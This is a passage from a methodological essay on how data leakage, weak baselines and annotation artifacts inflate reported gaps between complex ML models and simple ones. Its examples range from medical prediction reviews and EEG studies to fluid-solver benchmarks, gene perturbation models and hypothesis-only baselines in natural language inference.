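In the low-risk group the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the high-risk group machine learning was ahead by 0.34, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.47.

For a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75, the average advantage of 0.34 on the logit scale in the high-risk comparisons is a gain of about 0.06 in AUC. The logit of 0.75 is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, and adding 0.34 gives 1.44, which converts back to an AUC of about 0.81. In the low-risk group the average advantage is zero, but the interval corresponds to AUCs from 0.71 to 0.78 for the same regression, so a real gain of 0.03 remains possible.

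The 0.06 can't all be attributed to leakage, because bias covers any fault that makes a comparison unfair, such as giving the two models different predictors. Leakage was still common in these studies. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running web survey by Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton University, lists 48 of the 71 studies as having chosen features on the training and test data together. But in Sharma's experiment, choosing features with the test labels helped logistic regression more than it helped forests, so this error may not explain machine learning's advantage. The averages also mix different kinds of model. The most common machine-learning method in the review was the classification tree, used in 30 studies, and a short tree is a transparent baseline.

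A recent review of pregnancy outcomes, *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), reached similar results by comparing the methods within each study. It found 48 articles that reported AUCs for both machine learning and logistic regression. The median advantage of the best machine-learning model was 0.01 for preterm birth, 0.01 for babies small for their gestational age and 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the stillbirth result was statistically significant, and it came from few studies. Pooling the preterm-birth studies gave an advantage of 0.03, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.06, but results varied widely between studies. The comparison also somewhat favours machine learning, which accounted for 1,163 of the 1,439 models in the full review, so its best model was usually picked from more attempts.

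These small gaps do not rule out leakage. Zhang and colleagues rated every model's evaluation as at high risk of bias, and some studies used predictors that could not be known at the time of prediction, such as birth weight or the method of delivery. These predictors may have raised both scores, as the proxies did in the civil war data.

### Reviews that do find an advantage

Two recent reviews of heart disease studies report that machine learning outperformed conventional methods by 0.09. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies on detecting obstructed coronary arteries, with 89,143 patients, and reported an interval of 0.05 to 0.13 for the gap. Yu, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, pooled studies of patients treated for a heart attack.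 The machine-learning models had an average AUC of 0.88 for predicting death, against 0.79 for the conventional scores.

Leakage is not the obvious explanation for the first result. The advantage was 0.10 in the studies with external validation (testing on data collected independently of the training data) and 0.08 in the others. A leak caused by duplicated patients or a faulty split would normally disappear in an independent dataset. A proxy feature could survive if hospitals all record it the same way, so external validation doesn't rule out all leakage. The interval for the 0.10 is also very wide, and its lower end is close to zero. Still, Guo and colleagues found broadly the same results when they kept only the studies at low risk of bias.

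The baselines in both reviews were mainly established clinical scores, so a weak baseline is a serious alternative explanation for the gap. Logistic regression even counted as machine learning, and in two of the 12 coronary studies it was the model that beat the traditional approach. Across all the studies in that review, logistic regression averaged 0.78, random forests 0.81 and XGBoost 0.82, although on different patients. Logistic regression was therefore only 0.03 to 0.04 below the other two, less than half the gap of 0.09.

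The heart-attack review has the same problem and less external validation, since only two of its ten studies tested their models on independent data. Logistic regression was the only machine-learning method in one study and performed best in another. The highest score, an AUC of 0.99, came from a study of 656 patients at a single hospital. That study's method creates artificial cases, which is safe only if the researchers separate the test data first. Yu and colleagues nonetheless rated most of the studies at low risk of bias.

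Other reviews compare the average score of regression models from some studies with the average score of machine-learning models from others, and their results differ. For pancreatic cancer, *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* found neural networks ahead of logistic regression, and logistic regression ahead of random forests. For stroke, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reported an average AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and the regression scores from 0.78 to 0.87. For a complication of stomach-cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reported averages of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression on external data. That comparison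 rests on two machine-learning studies and four regression studies, and the difference could be due to chance. Because the patients differ from study to study, these averages are weak evidence about any one gap.

### Leaky and clean studies of the same disease

Another kind of review sorts black-box studies by whether they have leakage and compares their scores. This shows how much of a very high score can come from leakage, though it doesn't measure the gap between a black-box model and a simple one.

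Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often cut each recording into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. If they then split the segments at random, segments from the same person end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising the person. Racz and Csukly checked for this error and for feature selection on the whole dataset. Of 119 evaluations, 74 had at least one of these errors, 25 had neither and 20 were too poorly described to tell. At least 62% of the evaluations therefore had leakage, or 79% if all the unclear ones did.

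Median accuracy was 97% in the leaky evaluations and 86% in the clean ones. Some of that difference could come from the choice of dataset or model, but six papers evaluated the same data both ways. In their seven comparisons, average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when no person appeared in both the training and test sets.

Racz and Csukly then repeated the test on three public datasets with three kinds of model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the faulty split added.

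| Model | 84 people | 28 people | 77 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on images made from the signal | 4.0 | 28.3 | 12.8 |
| Boosted decision trees on several hundred calculated features | 13.2 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| Large pre-trained EEG model with a linear classifier | 13.0 | 25.2 | 29.4 |

All the increases except the increase of 4.0 were statistically reliable. In a separate test with one averaged record per person, using the whole dataset to choose features added between 7 and 10 points.

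Studies that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans have a similar problem. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) sorted 44 studies by their risk of leakage. Average accuracy was 78.5% in the 27 low-risk studies, 91.3% in the 11 whose methods were unclear and 97.1% in the six high-risk ones. Accuracy was at most 90% in every low-risk study and at least 95% in every high-risk one.

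The review's most striking figure, a fall from 94% to 66%, comes from *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021). Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues cut three-dimensional scans of 200 people into flat slices and trained a neural network to recognise Alzheimer's. The network classified 94% of the test slices correctly when they split the slices at random into training and test sets, but 66% when they kept all of each person's slices in the same set. They also gave each person a random diagnosis, which left nothing to learn about the disease. Their networks still scored about 95% with the random split, and about 50% with the split by person. For early Parkinson's disease, splitting by person gave roughly 50% even with the real diagnoses. The 94% to 96% that the networks reached with the random split, on the larger of two datasets, was therefore no evidence that they could detect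 the disease.

Young and colleagues also found that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The early figure is two studies out of three, so the size of the fall is unreliable. But the later figure suggests that this error is now much less common among the studies they reviewed than it appears to be in research on EEG and schizophrenia.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) compared 19 studies using its own leakage score. Accuracy averaged 95.5% in studies with high leakage and 80.2% in studies with none. Many of the leaky studies used blood measurements that doctors also use to define the disease. But when Hossain and colleagues added such measurements to clean data, the accuracy of four models rose by only 1 to 8 points. Models trained on the clean data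 already scored between 92.5% and 97.5%, so they had little room to improve. Those scores are also far above the 80.2% average of the leak-free studies, so much of the 15-point difference between leaky and leak-free studies probably comes from some datasets being easier than others.

### Why 648 papers is a count and not a rate

The largest number in this literature comes from the running survey at Princeton University. Its May 2024 version lists 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 papers. This count alone doesn't measure how common leakage is, because calculating a rate also requires the number of papers that the reviewers checked.

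Only 20 of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together they examined 1,014 papers and found faults in 560, or 55%. The other 21 reviews add 88 faulty papers out of an unknown total, and several of them exist only because someone had found a fault in one particular study. Across the 20 reviews with a known total, the share of faulty papers ranges from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in two others. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 faulty papers. Excluding it lowers the overall share from 55% to 48%.

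Even the 55% is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. People tend to review a field for leakage when they already suspect it, which pushes the figure up. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, which pushes it down. None of the four leaks in the civil war studies was visible from the text alone. The count also depends on the compilers' decisions. It was 329 papers from 20 reviews in Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint and 294 from 22 in the published article. A more basic limitation for the question of gaps is that the survey includes papers whether or not they compared a black box with anything simpler.

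### From a gap to a probability

Suppose that we did know how common leakage was in some field. We would still need to know how often a large gap appears with a leak and how often it appears without one. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

P(leak | gap) = P(gap | leak) × P(leak) / [P(gap | leak) × P(leak) + P(gap | clean) × P(clean)]

P(leak | gap) is the probability that a study has leakage, given that it shows a large gap. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

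Suppose 300 of 1,000 studies leak. In the first field, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones, so only 5% of the clean studies show a large gap, compared with 50% of the leaky ones. That makes 35 clean studies and 150 leaky ones with a large gap, so a study with a large gap has an 81% chance (150/185) of leaking.

In the second field, simple models do very badly at the task whether or not the data leak, as a weighted sum of the pixels does at recognising objects in photographs. Suppose a large gap appears in 95% of the leaky studies and 90% of the clean ones. Then 285 leaky studies and 630 clean ones show a gap, so the probability that a study with a large gap is leaky is 285/915, or 31%. That is barely higher than the 30% we started with before looking at the gap.

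The answer also depends on how common leakage was to begin with:

| Share of studies that leak | Probability of leakage after a large gap, first field | Probability of leakage after a large gap, second field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 10% |
| 30% | 81% | 31% |
| 55% | 92% | 56% |

The civil war study is the only source here that could supply real values for the formula, and it covers only 12 papers. All four leaky papers claimed better performance than logistic regression, and none of the eight clean papers did. By the exact method used earlier, zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to 37% among clean studies. The civil war papers look like the first field, but there are too few of them to establish how strongly a gap suggests leakage.

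The EEG review lets us estimate roughly how often a high score comes with leakage, but not how often a large gap does. About three quarters of the leaky evaluations reported accuracy above 92%, compared with about a quarter of the clean ones, so a score that high is about three times as likely with a leak as without one. Among the evaluations that Racz and Csukly could classify, the odds of leakage were about three to one, and a score above 92% raises them to about nine to one, a probability of 90%. If only 30% of the evaluations leaked, the same score would raise the probability to 56%.

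Bayes' rule also gives the probability of leakage when no large gap appears. In the first field, 150 of the 300 leaky studies and 665 of the 700 clean ones show no large gap. So 18% of these 815 studies have a leak, compared with 30% of all 1,000 studies.

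## When is a large gap real signal, or only a weak baseline?

A large gap is weak evidence of a leak in fields where clean data often produce large gaps too. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, as part of a long dispute over whether a model has to be less accurate for people to be able to read it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, that is, tables whose columns, such as age or the number of past arrests, each bear on the outcome. If Rudin is right, a large gap between the two kinds of model on such data should arouse suspicion.

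### Rudin's case and the COMPAS example

Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models it found were sparse, meaning they used few features.

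Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add a theoretical reason. For many datasets, a large number of different models come close to the lowest possible error, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. They limit the claim about similar accuracy to tabular data and accept that neural networks have the advantage for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

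Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short rule list, produced an alternative with three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates.

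The short list is also less exposed to clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and each mistake is independent, the share of 130-item forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

COMPAS is nevertheless poor evidence about complex models. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. It is a black box because the company keeps it secret. The fact that three rules can replace it therefore doesn't show that they could replace a complicated model, such as a forest of 500 trees. Rudin's better evidence is two studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did, under many definitions of it.

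A more general objection is that "interpretable" covers a wide range of models. Rudin defines it separately for each field, and some neural networks for images qualify. Rudin and colleagues also concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. A transparent baseline has to be small enough to read in full, so it may well lose accuracy for that reason. Rudin also accepts that finding a good readable model can take a lot of expertise and computing. The claim that some readable model would match the black box can therefore be true even when the black box far outperforms a quickly fitted logistic regression.

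### A ladder of baselines

Some tabular datasets do produce large gaps. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared several models on seven public datasets using macro F1. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases that a model finds, and macro F1 averages this score over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
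|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spambase | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Covertype | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

The first three datasets fit Rudin's claim, since XGBoost leads logistic regression by less than 0.04. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land, XGBoost scores nearly twice as high as logistic regression, a gap of 0.47. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, closes 79% of that gap and leaves 0.10, so most of XGBoost's lead comes from thresholds and combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express. On Gesture, the tree closes only 54% of the gap.

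Using several baselines, from a fixed rule through a weighted sum to a tree or an additive model, is more informative than using any one of them. It also protects against choosing a weak baseline, since the tree is the worse baseline on Credit but much better on Car.

The Covertype figures need two qualifications. First, the score doesn't show whether the tree is short enough to read. Second, each row is a 30-metre square of forest in northern Colorado, and ordinary cross-validation puts neighbouring squares in both the training and test data. This is fair if the aim is to fill in a map of the same forest, but for a claim about other forests it would be a leak that rewards models for memorising places.

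Elhadri and colleagues built a readable neural network that scored 0.878 on Covertype. It adds up features described by short rules of about two conditions each. But a prediction on Covertype uses 115 of these features on average, so few people could follow it as a whole.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of readable models. It shows how much the choice of baseline matters, but it can't measure the gap because it includes no black box. The study tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on another 79. It limited trees to six successive questions because deeper trees often have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

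On tasks that predict a quantity, the methods ranked in a clear order, with the explainable boosting machine (a kind of additive model) at the top and plain linear models near the bottom. A black box that beats linear regression on such a task may have captured only a few curved relationships. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's size, balance or shape which method would do best, so it is safest to run several. They left out tasks with more than two classes, which account for the three largest gaps in the table above (Gesture, Covertype and Car).

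Complex models have also improved since Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally have no advantage on tables. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones, and then applied to new tables. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27 models on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. The analysis began with older methods and added 20 newer ones roughly in order of release. A model counted as irreplaceable on a dataset if it was the best there and every other model did significantly worse. TabPFNv2, a foundation model, would have been irreplaceable on 17 datasets when it came out, and TabICLv2, from 2026, still is on nine. On nine other datasets, no newer model improved on the older methods.

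Those older methods include random forests and XGBoost, so these counts do not measure the gap between black boxes and transparent models. They show that new, statistically reliable leads are common on tables that look clean. One of these leads may be false. The model TabSTAR looked unusually strong on particular datasets, but its developers had trained it on some of TabArena's datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that odd results like this can help identify leaks.

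### Testing the gap on new data

A ladder shows what kind of rule produces the gap, but it can't show that the rule is legitimate, since a tree can exploit a leak as well as XGBoost can. To check legitimacy, researchers need data that the suspected leak cannot have reached. They should run both the black box and the baseline on it, because a fall in the black box's score alone may only mean that the new test is harder. The gap will shrink or disappear on the new data if it came from the leak, and remain if it is real.

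The best-known retest concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. Many teams had chosen their models by their scores on the same test images, so some of the apparent progress might not have been real. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best neural network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. An older method, which applies a linear classifier to hand-designed summaries of the image, dropped from 35.1% to 24.1%. The gap between them was 47.8 points on the old images and 48.1 on the new ones.

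If the gap persists on new photographs from the same kind of source, repeated use of the test set did not cause it. The gap could still come from shortcuts, because the new photographs are likely to share the same backgrounds. A network that recognises cows by the grass would also do well on them.

External validation in medicine goes further by changing the hospital, equipment and patients, although some proxy features remain predictive even then. It does not strengthen a weak baseline, which is why it could not settle the coronary comparison by Guo and colleagues.

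Forecasts offer a stricter test, because an outcome that hasn't happened yet can't leak into the inputs. Weather models are the clearest success. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained a neural network called GraphCast on weather up to 2017 and tested it on 2018. It beat the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. A leak was still possible, because the historical data for a given hour also draw on observations from the following hours. Lam and colleagues therefore chose starting times at which both models' inputs drew on the same few hours of later observations.

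Live forecasts remove that concern. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own AI model daily alongside its physics-based one, and it reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. This is strong evidence of real signal because the forecasts were made before the weather occurred and specialists had spent decades developing the baseline.

### Weak baselines for fluid equations

In many other comparisons with physics-based methods, the baseline was much weaker. Engineers describe the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. Standard solvers divide space into cells and compute an approximate solution step by step. Many teams have trained neural networks to produce similar solutions faster. The dispute in this example is only about the choice of baseline, not about leakage.

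In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper comparing the speed of learned and standard solvers on fluid-related equations. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster. They then checked these 76 against two rules.

Their first rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver runs faster with larger cells, but its answer is less accurate. Many teams timed their network against the solver that had produced its training data, which used very small cells, even though the network was less accurate than that solver. The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation, since a poor choice can be hundreds of times slower than a good one.

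Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim let a paper pass a rule when they were unsure, so the count of 60 is more likely to be too low than too high. They also reran ten results with stronger baselines, and the standard solver beat the network in seven. In one of those seven, a network that had been 24 times faster than the original baseline was ten times slower than the stronger one. In one of the other three, the network went from 1,000 times faster to seven times faster when they replaced a solver on a 64 by 64 grid with a more elaborate method on a 7 by 7 grid.

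The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The search also ended in April 2023 and covered only fluid-related equations. Still, papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, and the largest gaps were the most likely to be false, as with leakage.

Selective reporting makes the published gaps look even better, because abstracts rarely mention relative speed when a method is slower. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method researchers know is slower than standard solvers for these problems. Relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the first group and 8% of the second.

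### The dispute over gene perturbation

In biology, researchers have argued both sides of the question about weak baselines. They can switch off or activate a gene in living cells, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene, and every pair of genes, in every kind of cell would take far too many experiments, so several teams have trained deep neural networks to predict the results. Some of these networks are foundation models pretrained on data from millions of cells.

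In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep models against deliberately simple baselines, and none beat them. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reported a simple method that outperformed the best deep models. In *Systema*, a benchmark of ten datasets, two baselines that only average measured effects did about as well as three established deep models.

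One of these averages is the same for every single-gene perturbation. It ignores which gene the experimenters changed, so it shouldn't be able to do the task at all. Its success is a baseline alarm, and what it exposes here is the way of scoring. A common score is the correlation, across all genes, between the predicted change and the measured change. Write the measured effect of perturbation *p* as

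*y*ₚ = *m* + *s*ₚ

where *m* is the response that all perturbations share, such as signs of stress, and *s*ₚ is the part specific to *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* accounts for 70% of the variance and *s*ₚ for 30%, and that the two are uncorrelated. Predicting *m* every time then gives a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

Suppose a deep model predicts *m* plus a noisy estimate of *s*ₚ, with a noise variance of 0.5 on the same scale. Its estimate of the specific part correlates with the truth at 0.61, which would be useful to a biologist, but its overall score is 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82, slightly below that of the uninformative average. The overall score hides this signal, but it also reflects a real flaw in the model, which exaggerates changes it can't predict well. Multiplying its estimates of the specific part by 0.375 would raise its score to 0.90, above that of the average.

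Defenders of deep learning took up the first point. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes scores with a calibrated scale, on which an uninformative prediction marks the bottom and a positive control, a prediction that should do well, marks the top. A later reply to the critics, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (October 2025), attributes the negative results largely to the scores rather than the models. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, accept part of this defence. They conclude that several deep models beat simple baselines on calibrated scores, but also that models of this kind rarely outperform simple baselines at predicting perturbations.

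The choice of data can also make a baseline look better than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a baseline that uses a majority vote for each gene to predict whether the gene responds to a perturbation and in which direction. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest why foundation models perform poorly. Most gene activity is unrelated to the perturbation, so a model that learns to reproduce all of it may lose the small part that matters. They trained linear classifiers to identify the perturbation from the internal representations of three foundation models. These did worse than classifiers trained on a simple linear compression of the raw data.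 Their own deep model separates the unrelated activity from the response to the perturbation, and they report large gains on pairs of genes that did not appear together in its training data.

Newer results remain mixed, and the best method often depends on the metric. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the average of the training effects reached a correlation of 0.267, compared with 0.076 for GEARS, a well-known deep model. There is still much room for improvement, since averaging the most similar perturbations in the training data would give 0.592 if they could be picked perfectly. That figure is a ceiling obtained through a deliberate leak, in which the true answers are used to pick the perturbations.

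A stronger baseline uses the measured effect of the same perturbation in other cell lines (cell populations that laboratories keep growing). In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), averaging these effects gave the highest correlation of eleven methods, because most effects carry over from one cell line to another. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a deep model that ranked first in 8 of 12 comparisons with four other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. The model beat every baseline at discrimination, which measures whether a prediction resembles the right perturbation more than the others. It scored 0.749 on one cell line and 0.644 on another, compared with 0.709 and 0.569 for the effects from other cell lines. That baseline, however, had the higher correlation on both. On the second cell line,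 predicting no change gave an average error of 0.014, while the five deep models had errors between 0.14 and 0.20.

These results can all be correct. Someone who wants to know which gene to switch off needs good discrimination, while someone who wants to predict the resulting activity levels needs a small error. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, recommends choosing the score by the intended use and describes the dispute as unsettled. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, because otherwise either side can pick the one on which it wins.

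Which method does better can also depend on the test data. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, studied the reverse task of identifying, from a cell's gene activity, which gene the experimenters had switched off. They compared a linear method with ExPert, a deep network, by how often each ranked the right gene in the top ten of 1,157 candidates, which would happen by chance just under 1% of the time.

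| What was new in the test data | Linear method | ExPert |
|---|---|---|
| Cell line | 53.9% | 42.6% |
| Donor | 38.1% | 25.8% |
| Condition, with the same donor in the training data | 44.2% | 75.2% |
| Average over all 34 tests | 44.9% | 48.2% |

ExPert leads on average, but its whole advantage comes from donors whose cells were already in its training data under another condition. This lead is real for a laboratory studying the same donors under new conditions, but it is leakage when used to support a claim about new patients, for whom the linear method is the better choice.

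## How does a model that sees only part of the input expose a shortcut?

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of the input, without something the task requires, such as the photograph a question is about. It should do no better than guessing, so if it beats chance, the part it sees must contain hints about the answer. This expected score makes the result easy to interpret, whereas it is hard to say in advance how well a simple model should do when it sees the same data as a more complex one. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can even withhold the question and show the model only the answer options.

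*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a four-step method: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. Training a new model matters because one trained only on complete examples may fail on reduced ones just because they are unlike its training data.

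Chance here means the score from always giving the most common answer. If *x* is the visible part and *y* the answer, the best accuracy that any model can reach from *x* is

average over *x* of [max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*)]

If *x* and *y* are unrelated, P(*y* | *x*) is the same for every *x*, and the formula gives the share of the most common answer. A score reliably above that share therefore shows that the visible part of the input is related to the answer. A small excess can be luck. On 1,000 test items with three equally common answers, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a score of 35% would be very weak evidence of a relationship.

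### Sentence pairs

The method became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured usable information on this task. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its creators showed online workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each pair consists of a caption, called the premise, and one of the worker's sentences, called the hypothesis.

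In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how much the workers' hypotheses revealed about the correct answers by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Using little more than counts of words and neighbouring word pairs, it got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the same baseline scored about 35%.

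*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found the same thing at the same time with a neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI. Feng and colleagues later reached 70.1% with BERT. These scores are so close to the word-count model's that most of the hints must lie in single words and short phrases, which are nearly all that model can use.

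To find the giveaway words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word *w* occurs with each label *l*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

A word with no connection to the answer would score about a third. The table shows some of the words that scored far more.

| Word in the hypothesis | Label it points to | Times counted | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradicts | 52 | 100% |
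| sleeping | contradicts | 108 | 88% |
| cat | contradicts | 49 | 84% |
| tall | neither | 44 | 93% |
| because | neither | 23 | 83% |
| instrument | follows | 20 | 90% |

The words reflect how people write such sentences quickly. Most of the photographs show somebody doing something, so an easy way to contradict the caption is to write that the person is asleep. Many photographs show dogs, which is probably why the contradictions often mention cats. For a sentence that might be true, workers added a detail or reason missing from the caption. For one that had to be true, they used a vaguer word, such as "instrument" for "guitar". The instructions may have made this worse. Their example of a true sentence for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs that a sentence had to be true.

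Poliak and colleagues tried the baseline on ten datasets. It clearly beat always choosing the most common answer on six of them and did no better on the other four. On one of those four, both methods scored 85.3%. The baseline's largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

A hint can reflect knowledge about the world rather than a flaw in the data. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the baseline scored 86.6%, higher than the best published model with the full input (80.6%). Some of the baseline's success came from correctly guessing that "experts" are sentient and a "campaign" is not, which a good language model ought to know.

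Hypotheses written by language models give away the label even more often than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses. BERT classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always as a contradiction. A naive Bayes classifier with only ten words as features exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

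The same weakness appears outside language. How strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein depends on how the two fit together. *ToxBench* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which a model given only the drug molecule predicted binding strength with a correlation of 0.749, while a model trained on drug-protein interactions reached 0.687.

### Whether the full model takes the shortcut

A successful partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given the full input uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaway words. But a model that used only those words would have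 got nearly all the hard items wrong, so the 72.7% is also evidence that this model used the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a full-input model relies on the shortcuts that partial-input models expose. They took items that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a caption about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but it follows from their new caption, which puts her on the ox in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still give the old answer. On the 300 items from SNLI, the full-input model RoBERTa was right about 73% of the time. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the hypothesis was merely possible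 given the old caption but followed from the new one, so it may still have relied partly on the shortcut.

Rewriting items by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other item. The new premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so a model that reads both should switch to "neither". When they had first given another answer, models trained on MultiNLI switched only 47% to 82% of the time. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, switched to "no answer" at least 97% of the time, even though partial-input baselines do very well on that dataset. A model's reliance on a shortcut therefore has to be measured on that model, not inferred from a partial-input baseline's score.

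When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the MultiNLI training data, one model's switching rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model now uses the sentences' meaning, because random pairs share few words and a model that only checks for shared words would also pass the swap test.

### A fake-news corpus that one column solves

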